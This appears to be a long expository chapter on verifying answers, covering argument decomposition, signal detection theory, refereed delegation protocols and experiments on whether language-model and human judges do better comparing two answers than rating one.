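### One step per judge

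An alternative to reading a whole text repeatedly is to divide it among several judges. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), the research organisation Ought split arguments up and showed each judge a single step. If this works, a longer argument needs more judges, but no judge has to think harder.

The arguments were about film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or at least 90% sure that it was false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations. A second expert picked out quotations that counted against each step. One judge might see a subclaim and its quotations, while another might see the main claim and its subclaims. Each judge gave a probability that the step's claim was true, given that evidence. The argument passed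 only if every step passed, which is the OR model again.

Ought analysed 49 arguments, with 207 steps in total. With the best settings, the method accepted only one of the 25 false claims, but it also accepted only 10 of the 24 true ones. The researchers chose these settings after seeing the data, and other settings did worse. Under the best rule, a step failed if roughly its most sceptical judge put it below 23%. Like the 64 gradings, this comes close to requiring unanimity, so it also rejects many true claims.

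The process rejected 14 of 24 true claims. The arguments averaged 4.2 steps, so this is about what one would expect if each sound step had a 19% chance of failing, independently of the others. At that rate, a flawless 20-step argument would pass less than 2% of the time. Some of the rejections were probably deserved, because the experts had built some of the arguments badly, but a longer argument also gives its author more chances to make mistakes. Assessing one claim about one film review took about 32 judgments, although a single person could have read the whole review.

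To examine the mistakes, Ought used a more moderate rule, under which the method accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones. In eight of the nine false acceptances, the judges overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. None established that the politics was the reason for the excitement, which was actually due to the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could answer only with quotations, and had nothing to quote to show that evidence was missing.

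Judges had too little context to catch other misleading steps. For example, the words "kids" and "brats" made a film seem to be about high-school activists. The evidence that the people in it were older was scattered across a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and a rebuttal could use only 200.

In six of the twelve false rejections, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. In one review, a paragraph describes a decent woman putting up with one small cruelty after another until she snaps. The paragraph as a whole shows that the reviewer liked the film, though each sentence alone is only weak evidence of the film's quality. This is a robust argument, made up of many weak signs. After the experts split it into steps that each had to stand alone, the judges rejected it.

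## What does a second answer give the judge?

Ought's judges and the graders of DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs had only one answer to judge. A second answer may change three things for the judge, and experiments often change all three together. First, the judge may have a guarantee that exactly one of the answers is right. Second, the judge can compare the answers with each other instead of with a remembered standard. Third, the places where the answers differ may narrow down where a flaw can be, and this is the only one of the three changes that reduces the number of steps to check.

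### A guarantee that one answer is right

Suppose two derivations, A and B, each n steps long, reach different results by unrelated routes, so the judge learns nothing from comparing them. The one-is-right promise holds, so one derivation is flawless, and the other has a single flaw at a random step. The judge starts from even odds. After the judge checks k steps of A and finds no flaw, the chance that A is flawed is (n − k)/(2n − k), the same as for a judge who saw only A.

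Splitting the checks between the two answers makes the judge less accurate. After k clean checks on A and j on B, the chance that A is flawed is (n − k)/(2n − k − j). If the judge has cleared 50 steps of each, that chance is one half, the same as before any checks. A judge who can make 50 checks chooses correctly 75% of the time by using them all on one answer, and 62.5% of the time by splitting them equally. A judge who sees A alone, and accepts it unless one of 50 checks finds a flaw, is also right 75% of the time.

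So the promise by itself doesn't reduce the number of checks, but it makes a discovered flaw more useful, because a flaw in A also proves that B is sound. One flawed step is then enough to prove either verdict. This matters a great deal if somebody can point to the flaw, but a judge working alone still has to find it.

Outside an experiment, two conflicting results show only that at least one is wrong. Suppose that derivations A and B each independently have an even chance of being sound, and that two wrong derivations never reach the same result. If their results conflict, the judge should lower the chance that A is sound from 1/2 to 1/3, because it is equally likely that only A is sound, only B is sound, or neither is. Finding a flaw in A then raises B's chance from 1/3 to 1/2, where it stood before the judge saw A. Longer derivations are more likely to both be wrong. With a 1% error rate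 per step, two 100-step derivations that disagree are both wrong 46% of the time, and two 1,000-step derivations that disagree are almost always both wrong.

When a question has only two possible results and the judge hears an argument for each, one of the arguments is guaranteed to reach the right result. In *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, Kol and Raz (2014) study a verifier who hears one party argue that a circuit outputs 0 and another argue that it outputs 1. The argument for the correct output could still contain a bad step, so Kol and Raz also assume that one party follows the protocol honestly.

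### A shared yardstick

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on noisy evidence, provides formulas for judging one item and for choosing between two. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, list jury verdicts, medical diagnosis and factory inspection among the theory's uses. Applied to answers, the theory treats the judge's impression of quality as a number that varies randomly around an average. The judge's sensitivity, written d', is the difference between the average impressions of sound and flawed answers, divided by the standard deviation of that random variation.

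A judge who sees one answer accepts it if the impression exceeds some threshold. An unbiased judge sets this threshold halfway between the average impressions of sound and flawed answers, so each average is d'/2 away from it. If the noise is normally distributed, the judge classifies an answer correctly with probability Φ(d'/2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. A judge who sees one sound and one flawed answer picks the one that makes the better impression. The difference between the two impressions averages d', but its standard deviation is √2 because the variances of the two independent noises add, so the judge is right with probability Φ(d'/√2).

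For d' = 1, this gives 69% correct on one answer and 76% on a pair. The table also includes a judge who sees one answer at a time and whose standard is one unit too strict or too lenient, when half the answers are flawed.

| Sensitivity d' | One answer, standard at the midpoint | One answer, standard one unit off | Pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 60% | 56% | 64% |
| 1 | 69% | 62% | 76% |
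| 2 | 84% | 74% | 92% |
| 3 | 93% | 84% | 98% |

The judge of a pair knows that only one of the two answers is sound, so the impression of B is also evidence about A. This extra evidence raises accuracy from 69% to 76%. A judge who read A twice, with fresh noise each time, and averaged the two impressions would also be right 76% of the time. For the same amount of reading, then, the formulas give the pair no advantage as long as the standard stays at the midpoint. A second answer can still be better than a second reading if the noise comes from the answer itself, as when clumsy prose makes a sound proof look bad on every reading.

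Comparing two answers helps when the judge's standard shifts. Suppose the judge is tired and everything looks one unit worse than it should. With d' = 1, a judge of single answers then accepts 31% of the sound ones and rejects 93% of the flawed ones. In a pair, both impressions fall by one unit, so the difference between them stays the same and the judge is still right 76% of the time. Comparison also removes differences in harshness between judges. A harsh referee and a generous one may disagree about whether a paper is good enough but still agree on which of two papers is better.

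Standards do change in practice. Stanislaw and Todorov report that factory inspectors often detect fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their standard changes, not because they get worse at telling good items from bad. Radiologists were once disturbed that colleagues classified the same X-ray differently, until it emerged that different standards were part of the reason. *Relating Approach-to-Target and Detection Tasks in Animal Psychoacoustics* describes the extra work that a standard involves. An animal that must report whether it heard a sound needs a threshold, which it has to remember and adjust to the set of sounds in the session. If it only has to indicate whether the sound came from the left or the right, it can compare the sound at its two ears. However, this difference had a subtle effect on the experimental data.

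Comparing two answers cancels out a shift in the judge's standard only if the shift affects both impressions equally. A referee who reads one 200-page proof in March and the other in June may apply different standards, so comparison could help least with long answers. A comparison also shows only which answer looks better, so unless one is guaranteed to be right, the judge still doesn't know whether either is acceptable.

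The figures in the table depend on the assumptions that the noise is normal and that sound and flawed answers vary equally. Stanislaw and Todorov call the second assumption particularly suspect. It seems doubtful for long answers too, since some flaws are obvious and others nearly invisible. A more general result links the two tasks and doesn't require normal noise. A judge who sees one answer at a time accepts a larger share of both sound and flawed answers as the standard moves from strict to lenient. If we plot the share of sound answers accepted against the share of flawed answers accepted, the area under the curve equals the share of pairs that the judge should get right.

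Even the predicted √2 advantage does not always appear. Langley (2006), in *d' is not appropriate for contrasting yes-no and forced-choice recognition*, notes that research on detecting signals confirms it, but that it sometimes fails when people discriminate between two kinds of stimuli. Telling a sound argument from a flawed one looks more like discrimination. But there is an old precedent for applying this kind of theory to such material. The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, extended it from physical stimuli to judgments of the excellence of specimens on an educational scale.

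None of these formulas includes the answer's length, and having a second answer to compare against does not help more as answers get longer. Suppose the judge's overall impression is the sum of its impressions of the steps, each with one unit of independent noise, and a flaw lowers the impression of its step by five units. Over 100 steps the noise adds up to 10 units, so d' is 0.5, and the judge is right 60% of the time on one answer and 64% on a pair. Over 10,000 steps the noise is 100 units, and the judge is right about 51% of the time on either task.

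### Where the answers differ

Suppose that two 100-step answers, A and B, share 95 steps and differ in the other five, and that exactly one of them is right. A flaw in a shared step would make both answers wrong, so the flaw must be in one of the five steps that differ. The judge checks those five steps in A and either finds the flaw or knows that A is right. This takes four checks on average, compared with about 75 when the flaw could be in any of A's 100 steps. The average would also be four for 10,000-step answers that differed in five steps.

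A judge who works from overall impressions also gains. Only the noise from the ten differing steps, five in each answer, now affects the choice, so the length of the shared part no longer matters. That noise adds up to √10, about 3.2 units, while the flaw is worth five. The judge is right 94% of the time instead of 64%.

The judge needs the promise to clear the 95 shared steps. Without it, comparing the answers can show which version of the other five steps is better, but it can't reveal a flaw in the shared steps, which would ruin both answers. A shared flaw is likely when one answer is a revision of the other, or when the same model wrote both.

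The same step can also be sound in one answer and unsound in the other. Suppose A assumes at step 12 that x is positive, while B allows x to be any number, and both divide by x at step 71. The division is safe only in A, because in B x could be zero. The judge therefore also has to check each differing step against all the other steps. That makes 485 pairs of steps, about a tenth of the 4,950 pairs in the whole answer.

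If the steps form a chain, the judge can find where two answers diverge without comparing every line. The two derivations give 36 and 72 because A drops a factor of two at step 62. The judge first compares line 50 in each and finds that they match, so the derivations diverge after that line. Line 75 differs, so they diverge by then. The judge keeps halving the range, comparing lines 62, 56, 59, 60 and 61. After seven comparisons in total, the judge knows that the derivations agree after step 61 and disagree after step 62, and one check of step 62 shows which derivation made the error.

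With a second answer, each comparison tests a whole block of steps, so the judge can halve the search, which was not possible with one answer. If the two records agree at one point and disagree at a later one, at least one of them must contain an error in between. This works only if the judge compares, at each point, everything that later steps use. If step 80 refers back to line 12, comparing line 50 alone is not enough.

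### Refereed delegation of computation

Cryptographers have turned this search into a protocol for checking computers. In *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum consider a client with a weak computer who gives the same job to several servers and trusts none of them. If the servers return different results, a referee, who may be the client, must determine which is correct without redoing the job. The protocol guarantees the correct result as long as one server is honest.

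Both servers run a program that takes, for example, a million steps. After each step the computer is in some *state*, meaning the complete contents of its memory and registers. The servers start from the same state and end in different ones. The referee asks each server for its state after step 500,000. If these match, the servers diverged in the second half, and if not, in the first. Each comparison halves the range again, and since 2 to the power of 20 is just over a million, 20 comparisons narrow it down to a single step. The servers agree on the state before this step and disagree on the state after it. The referee runs the step and rejects any server whose result does not match its own.

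The claim about length is strongest here because the referee's work grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so doubling the length of the program adds just one comparison. Rechecking one server's record, by contrast, takes a million checks.

A complete state can be enormous, so the servers send short fingerprints instead. *Outsourcing Computation* (Kong, Peikert and colleagues, 2019) describes how this works. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find two pieces of data that give the same string. Each server hashes its states, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single string remains at the top. It commits to this string before the referee asks any questions. When the server later reveals a state, it also supplies the strings along the path to the top, about 20 of them for a million states, and the referee recalculates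 the path. If the server has substituted a doctored state for the disputed step, the referee can tell because the strings no longer match.

The servers must also run exactly the same procedure, which is hard to arrange. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the protocol to training neural networks, where two honest servers can get different results from the same program. Computers round after each addition, so the order matters. If a machine rounds to whole numbers, 0.4 + 0.4 gives 1, and adding 100 gives 101. Starting with 100 and adding 0.4 twice gives 100. Graphics chips of different designs add numbers in different orders, and the referee would treat the mismatch as evidence of cheating. Arun and colleagues wrote a library that makes every chip add in the same order. With it, training a language model with a billion parameters took 67% longer on an A100, a chip common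 in data centres, and 374% longer on the smaller T4.

Verde finds the training step at which the servers diverged, then the first operation in that step where their results differ. The referee recalculates only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The servers save only some checkpoints during training. If there is a dispute, they rerun the disputed stretch and save more. With 20 checkpoints at each level, they repeat less than 6% of the training.

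The second answer is the main source of extra computation, since two servers have to run the whole program. Arun and colleagues estimate that the total computation, including the slower arithmetic, is less than ten times that of running the program once. They compare this with cryptographic proofs, which let a single server show that it ran a program correctly. The client can check such a proof with little computation, but producing it takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program.

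Theorists have also found advantages to having two parties. Kol and Raz show that with two competing provers, the verifier needs far fewer rounds of questions and much less communication than in an earlier protocol with a single prover. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2012), in *Two protocols for delegation of computation*, give a one-round protocol for two servers. Its guarantee holds however much computing power a cheating server has, whereas all the comparable one-round protocols for a single server relied on limits to that power.

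All of this requires at least one honest server. Arun and colleagues point out that if both cheat in different ways, the referee exposes one and accepts the other's wrong result. The judge who rejects A because of step 62 and never discovers that B goes wrong at step 80 is in the same position. If both servers return the same wrong result, the referee has no dispute to settle.

Kong and colleagues use payments instead of assuming honesty. If the two results match, each server gets a modest fee. If they differ, the referee settles the dispute and pays the winner a much larger sum and the loser nothing. If two servers agree to save effort by submitting the same made-up result, each then has a reason to break the agreement and do the job properly. Kong and colleagues prove that honest work is the only equilibrium, provided that the servers cannot make binding agreements to share the money. The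 referee then normally only has to check that the two results match.

### Choosing the better of two models

Unlike a computation, many things people want to compare have no prescribed next step. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) extends the idea to choosing the better of two predictive models whose inner workings are hidden. In its example, a researcher has two models that predict how proteins interact. Checking their predictions for a single case may require making the proteins and imaging them with an electron microscope, so the researcher wants to do as few experiments as possible.

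When the two models make the same prediction, they are both right or both wrong, so the case can't favour either one. The researcher needs to test only the cases on which they disagree. If these are common, the researcher can find them by random sampling. But two very accurate models may disagree on only a handful of cases among billions, and a random sample would almost certainly contain none of them.

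Two competing advisers, or *provers*, make up for this. Canetti and colleagues assume that one of them is honest, but the researcher doesn't know which. Suppose there are about a million possible inputs, and a prover says that the models disagree on 12 of them, seven in one half of the list and five in the other. If the true total is 11, at least one of the two smaller counts must also be wrong. The other prover points to a half with a false count, and the accused prover splits that half in two and gives a count for each part. After 20 rounds, they reach a single input. The researcher runs both models on it and sees which prover was lying.

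Once the researcher can trust the counts, they can randomly sample inputs on which the models disagree and pick the model that is right more often on them. The provers also report the true result for each sampled input. If their reports conflict, the researcher runs one experiment on a disputed input and relies on the prover who was right about it. Except with a small probability the researcher can set in advance, the chosen model's error rate is at most (1 + ε) times that of the better model. The number of samples needed grows with 1/ε², not with the number of possible inputs. With a single prover, the same accuracy would require experiments on almost all of the inputs.

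If some mistakes are worse than others, the guarantee weakens to a factor of 3 + ε. The provers may also have to go through every possible input, and the number of inputs doubles with each additional bit. Canetti and colleagues prove that no general protocol can avoid this, although provers who already know enough about the structure of the models can sometimes work efficiently. Finally, the guarantee is only relative. If both models are wrong on 40% of the proteins, the protocol selects a model that is wrong on at least 40% of them.

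### When nothing lines up

The two models answer the same questions, so the judge can compare their predictions one by one even if the models work in completely different ways. Two proofs of a theorem may not match up step by step, since one might use induction and the other a geometric construction. Both proofs also end with the theorem, so the judge can't start from a disagreement in their results. Without a promise that exactly one proof is right, both could be sound or both flawed, and a judge who wants to know which can be trusted may have to check every step of both, which is twice the work of judging one.

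Two calculations that take different routes are easier to compare if both happen to calculate the same intermediate quantity. Suppose A and B each take 100 steps and reach different final results, but both calculate the area of the same surface, A at step 40 and B at step 55. If they agree on the area, the error behind the conflict is probably in the last 60 steps of A or the last 45 of B. If they disagree, at least one has gone wrong by that point. Either way, one comparison cuts the search from 200 steps to about 100. Agreement on the area is also better evidence than a matching line in two nearly identical answers, because two separate routes are unlikely to reach the same wrong number by accident. However, it supports only the number, not every step that led to it.

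A second answer usually helps the judge less when the answers are essays. One writer might support a new tram line because it would relieve crowded buses, while another opposes it because similar projects have gone over budget. Both could be correct on every fact. The essays would then disagree only in their recommendations, and the judge would have to decide how much crowding and cost should count. Comparing the essays by the same standard may still help, since the judge can decide which makes the better case without deciding how good a case has to be.

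The judge could also make the essays comparable by asking both writers the same questions, such as how many passengers the line would carry and what it would cost. If the replies contradict each other, the judge can limit follow-up questions to those contradictions. Refereed delegation makes answers comparable in much the same way, by having both servers run the same program. But the program determines every state that matters to the result, while the judge of the essays has to think of the right questions. If neither writer mentions that the route crosses a flood plain, and the judge doesn't ask, comparing the essays won't reveal it.

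## Do judges do better when they see two answers?

Signal detection theory predicts that a judge who is right 69% of the time on single answers will be right 76% of the time when choosing between two. Most experiments use language models, which write many solutions to a problem and then try to pick a correct one. They usually pick better when they see solutions side by side. The gains are mostly between 2 and 10 percentage points, though some experiments showed no gain. Hardly any of the experiments vary the length of the answers.

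### Looking for the point where two solutions diverge

Zhao and colleagues told their judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to look for disagreements between solutions. The model wrote 200 solutions to each problem, checked each one on its own up to 50 times, and scored it by the share of checks it passed. If the three best solutions scored within five percentage points of one another but gave different final answers, the model compared them in pairs. It had to find each place where the two solutions diverged and decide which was right. It repeated each comparison 100 times, and the solution that won the most matchups became the final answer.

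| Problems solved | Most common answer | Single scores only | With comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (500 problems) | 460 | 457 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 118 | 125 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 75 | 94 | 97 |
| AIME 2024 (15) | 4 | 7 | 8 |

On MATH, scoring solutions one at a time did slightly worse than taking the most common answer. The top three scores averaged nearly 90%, which left almost no room to separate good solutions from bad ones. Comparisons helped most on MATH and LiveBench Math. Comparing three pairs 100 times each added only 300 model calls to as many as 10,000 single checks per problem. I doubt another 300 single checks would have helped as much, but Zhao and colleagues don't report that control, and each figure comes from a single run. They also removed the comparisons as a whole, so we can't tell how much the instruction to look for divergences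 contributed.

### The same solutions, alone and in pairs

Zhao and colleagues built a benchmark from hard cases left over from these runs. Each entry has a question, a correct response and a wrong one. In the scoring task, a model gets one response and judges whether it is correct. In the comparison task, it gets both responses, a guarantee that at least one is correct, and a suggestion to look for disagreements.

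| Model | Correct responses accepted | Wrong responses rejected | Average of the two | Predicted for pairs | Actual result on pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 76.5% | 31.0% | 53.8% | 56% | 43.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6% | 22.5% | 56.1% | 64% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.5% | 44.5% | 59.0% | 64% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 75.4% | 56.5% | 66.0% | 73% | 80.0% |
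| o1-preview | 100% | 68.8% | 84.4% | – | 84.5% |

Zhao and colleagues don't report the averages or the predictions, which are calculated here from their figures. The average is the fair comparison for the result on pairs, because guessing gives 50% on both. The prediction uses the signal detection formula, with each model's sensitivity calculated from the first two columns. It can't be calculated for o1-preview because that model accepted every correct response.

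Only Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking clearly improved when it saw both responses, and it gained twice as much as the formula predicts. Three models did about equally well on the two tasks. GPT-4o did worse than chance on pairs, and a majority vote over five attempts lowered its score to 35.4%, so it was repeating the same mistakes. The same vote raised Flash Thinking's score to 89.1%. Flash Thinking reasons at length before answering, which gives a model more opportunity to find where two solutions diverge, but o1-preview also reasons at length and did not improve.

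These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the table is weak evidence about today's best judges. But it shows that seeing a second answer doesn't always help, even when the prompt suggests looking for disagreements.

The benchmark also contains responses that reach the right final answer by coincidence despite a fatal error. GPT-4o rejected 22% of them and o1-preview 80%. Zhao and colleagues used these responses only in the scoring task. If one were compared with a sound solution, the final answers would match, so the judge would lose its most obvious clue to the error.

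### What counts as equal effort

A judge who compares answers usually reads more text, so a fair test has to hold the effort constant. Singh and colleagues had models rate solutions from 1 to 10, either one at a time or in pairs, and pick the solution with the best record. In the paired version, each solution was first compared with at least two others. The remaining comparisons paired solutions with similar records, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament.

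With 16 candidate solutions per problem, comparing solutions raised the success rate of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, from 66.1% to 73.3% on the programming benchmark CodeContests. On problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), it added ten percentage points. However, the model made up to three comparisons per solution and rated each solution on its own only once.

Singh and colleagues therefore also compared the two methods with 64 calls each, including the calls used to write the solutions. Single rating used 32 calls to write programs and 32 to rate each program once, while comparison used 16 calls to write programs and 48 to compare them. Another small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved about 33% of the programming problems with single rating and about 45% with comparison.

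Each comparison covers two programs, so with the same number of calls, each of the 16 programs is read six times on average, while each of the 32 is read once. Part of the 12-point gap may come from averaging more ratings.

Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) ran a better control in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*. They averaged repeated single ratings and measured effort as the total price of the text the model read and wrote. They tested single rating, Singh and colleagues' tournament, and their own method, in which the model rates random groups of four solutions together. They used GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-4B, with 128 candidate solutions per problem.

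With equal compute, groups of four still beat the better of the other two methods by 2 to 7 points on the mathematics benchmark HMMT and a set of puzzles. The advantage of seeing several solutions together mostly disappeared in programming, where all three methods reached about the same peak accuracy on LiveCodeBench. Singh and colleagues also used other programming benchmarks and had far fewer candidates, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other.

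### Breaking ties

Singh and colleagues also tested comparison on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real problems that users reported in open-source software. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each problem and then chose one, seeing only the problem report and the proposed changes. Comparison solved 100 problems (33.3%), single rating solved 85 (28.3%), and always taking the first patch solved 79 (26.3%). Singh and colleagues don't state how many calls each method used for checking.

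One of their examples fits the argument about differences well. A plotting library crashed when it had to draw empty text in a certain format. Two patches added the same condition before the same line of code, but one left that line unindented, which Python treats as an error, so the code would not run. A judge who reads the two patches together has only this difference to consider. The faulty patch won when the patches were rated singly, and the other won when they were compared.

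But the published rankings suggest that ties between single ratings could explain part of the gain. Singh and colleagues show three problems on which only comparison chose correctly. In all three, single rating chose patch 0, and its ranking then continued in numerical order at least as far as the correct patch. One ranking begins 0, 1, 3, 5, 6, 7, and patch 6 was correct. A ranking would look like this if several patches had tied for the top rating and the program had listed them in the order the model wrote them. Such a tie did occur on a LiveCodeBench problem, where the model gave 12 of 16 programs the maximum rating of 10, though only four of the 16 were correct.

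If the ratings were tied, the judge had no preference between the faulty patch and the other one, and a finer scale might have helped as much as a second answer. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea. Five open-weight models rated political texts from 1 to 9, for instance on how negative a campaign advertisement was. The models used only a few of the numbers (Llama 3.3 70B gave most advertisements a 1 or an 8), and ratings of this kind did worse than comparisons.

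A language model assigns a probability to every possible rating before it gives one, so the remedy is to average the ratings, weighted by those probabilities. If the model puts 60% on an 8 and 40% on a 6, the average is 7.2, which is more informative than a plain 8. With these averages and five worked examples in the prompt, single rating ranked the texts at least as well as comparison on all three datasets. For the largest Qwen model, the correlations with the human ranking were 0.87 for single rating and 0.84 for comparison on fear of immigration, 0.92 and 0.87 on negative advertisements, and 0.66 and 0.56 on grandstanding in Congress. The human ranking came from comparisons, which should have favoured comparison, if anything.

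Comparison kept an advantage in some cases when Licht and colleagues measured how far the scores were from human scores, not just whether the order matched. No text in this study is right or wrong, so the study doesn't test how well judges find flaws. Its results suggest that coarse ratings account for a good part of the benefit that other researchers attribute to seeing two answers.

*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), a study of replies to online hate speech, had similar results. It found no significant difference overall between rating replies singly and comparing them. When a model varied its single ratings, they could be clearly better than its comparisons. For Qwen 2.5 72B, agreement with the reference labels on coherence was 0.35 with single ratings and 0.25 with comparisons, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

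A judge choosing between two answers can also break a tie at random. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that two small OpenAI models often reversed their choice between runs on questions where they rated the two answers almost equally when scoring each one alone.

### What the judge is asked

Guan and Du kept the questions the same and changed only the number of answers a judge sees at once. Their judges each look at one aspect of a solution, such as its logic or its units. In the single version, five judges each approve or reject a solution, and the solution with the most approvals wins. In the comparison version, the same judges each pick the better of two solutions on their aspect. Comparison did better in all 15 combinations of three models and five kinds of problem. With GPT-5.2 as the solver, it raised accuracy from 36.6% to 39.8% on HMMT and from 62% to 70% on a task about legal chess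 moves.

Guan and Du also replaced the five aspects with a general question about which solution was better, asked five times. Comparing two solutions this way did worse than judging one solution at a time on the five aspects in nine of the ten combinations they tested. On HMMT with GPT-5.2, the general comparison reached 31.2%.

Ties also affect this experiment. Five approve-or-reject verdicts can produce only six different totals, so at least two of the eight solutions will always have equal totals. A random draw settles any tie for first place. Comparison also takes more input text because each judge sees every pair in both orders. Guan and Du estimate that it can take up to four times as much.

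Mathematical proofs are the closest case to an answer that a single flaw ruins, and scoring proofs one at a time has worked better than comparing them. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes ProofGrader, a grader that scores each proof by itself using additional context. It picked better proofs than a knockout tournament or a tournament of all pairs, whatever the number of candidates. The paper's explanation is that a strong grader with rich context matters more than repeated comparisons.

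ProofGrader also took less compute than the tournament of all pairs. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) reports that, for 16 proofs, a knockout takes 15 comparisons and a tournament of all pairs takes 120. Scoring each proof once takes 16 gradings.

### Mistakes that repetition does not remove

The best evidence that a second answer can expose a hidden flaw comes from one problem in Buvanesh and colleagues' experiments. The task is to find the smallest possible product of three positive numbers that satisfy three equations. Two products are possible, 576 and 1/576, so the answer is 1/576. Many solutions assume that all three numbers are greater than 1, which isn't given, and so find only 576. Of GPT-OSS-20B's 128 solutions, 67 gave the same wrong answer and 45 gave the correct one.

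Buvanesh and colleagues had the model rate one of the wrong solutions 20 times by itself and 20 times in random groups of four. The solution scored 10 out of 10 in 19 of the 20 trials when rated alone, but 1 or 2 in 17 of the 20 group trials. In one group, three solutions gave 576 and one gave 1/576. The model identified the conflict, checked whether the numbers could be smaller than 1, found that they could, and gave each of the three wrong solutions a 1.

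Seeing a conflicting result probably helped the judge reject the wrong solution. About 73% of random groups that include this wrong solution also include a correct one. A judge reading the wrong solution alone sees steps that follow from the opening assumption and has no particular reason to question that assumption. In 64 separate readings, the judge would have approved the solution nearly every time.

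To see how often this happens, Buvanesh and colleagues ran the whole rating procedure 20 times and, for every pair of a right and a wrong solution, estimated the probability p that the wrong one scored at least as high as the right one. They then split p into a squared bias of p² and a variance of p(1 − p). If the wrong solution scores at least as high 20% of the time, the squared bias is 0.04 and the variance is 0.16, so most of the error is inconsistency. If it does so every time, the squared bias is 1 and the variance is 0.

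Buvanesh and colleagues compared groups of one, two, four and eight solutions. Rating solutions one at a time produced more bias than rating them together. Larger groups also reduced variance more for the same money, since one call rates several solutions. But on LiveCodeBench, groups of eight had more bias than smaller groups, perhaps because eight programs are too many to compare at once. They settled on groups of four.

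More computation reduced the variance but eventually stopped reducing the bias. Between 10 and 20 rounds of rating in groups of four, the variance fell by 19% to 28%, while the squared bias changed by 8% at most. By round 20, bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error, and by extrapolation it would make up 91% to 99% with unlimited rounds. The bias fell early on because averaging more ratings helps whenever the right solution has the higher average rating, but further rounds only make the mistake more consistent when the wrong solution has the higher average.

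As a result, the method often failed to pick a correct solution when one was available. Its accuracy levelled off an average of 14.3 percentage points below the share of problems for which at least one of the 128 solutions was correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, had a similar problem on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on command-line tasks. With eight attempts per task, the accuracy of its choices levelled off about 9 points below what a perfect judge would have achieved.

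Changing the judge helped more than changing the number of solutions it saw. Replacing Qwen3.5-4B with the more capable GPT-OSS-20B as judge of Qwen's solutions raised accuracy from 67.6% to 75.0% on HMMT and from 57.0% to 71.6% on LiveCodeBench. Judges of similar quality also make different mistakes. Gemma-4-E4B had about as much bias as Qwen on LiveCodeBench, but the two disagreed on 13.9% of pairs, and each was right on about half of those.

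A judge may also be able to learn from pairs of answers and then judge answers one at a time. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes training a small model on pairs of responses that differ only in whether they satisfy a given criterion. The model then judged single responses. It scored 90.4 on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, 2.5 points higher than when trained on single responses alone.

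### Lawyers judging legal work

Evidence on human experts comes from law. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. The 30 tasks included revising an indemnification clause and preparing questions for jurors. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 do each task at three levels, with instructions to be excellent, good or intermediate in depth, precision and four other respects.

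For each task, a lawyer either scored three pieces of work against a detailed rubric or compared them in pairs. The comparisons matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, and the rubric scores did 54.2% of the time. Comparing two pieces took a median of 1.92 minutes, or about one minute per piece, while scoring one piece took a median of 4.73 minutes.

Some of this advantage comes from length. The better work tended to be longer, so Yang and colleagues collected 300 more comparisons after regenerating the weaker piece in each to reverse which was longer. They estimate that about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance is associated with length. Without that share, the comparisons' 66.9% would fall to about 56%, close to the rubric's 54.2%, though the rubric scores may also depend partly on length. Yang and colleagues note that good legal work may have to be longer because it covers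 more exceptions. They also suggest that the lawyers may have been quick partly because they used shortcuts, such as preferring the longer piece.

The rubric was a weak alternative to choosing between two answers. When Yang and colleagues used it to compare outputs of different quality criterion by criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. A single overall mark might have done better, but the lawyers never gave one. The outputs also differed in quality throughout. A lawyer can probably tell a thorough memo from a thin one in two minutes and still miss the one wrong filing deadline that makes the thorough memo dangerous.

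### Length and planted flaws

None of these comparison experiments planted a single flaw in an otherwise sound answer and then varied the answer's length. Yang and colleagues changed which piece was longer, but they were measuring a preference for length, not the effect of having more text to search.

Several of the experiments even shortened what the judge had to check. On SWE-bench, Singh and colleagues' judge saw only the changed lines of code. In Buvanesh and colleagues' experiments, GPT-OSS-20B judged the final write-up without the reasoning that led to it, while Qwen3.5-4B and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged summaries. For mathematics, Singh and colleagues told the judge to grade only the final answer, so an invalid step that still led to the right number would not have counted as a flaw.

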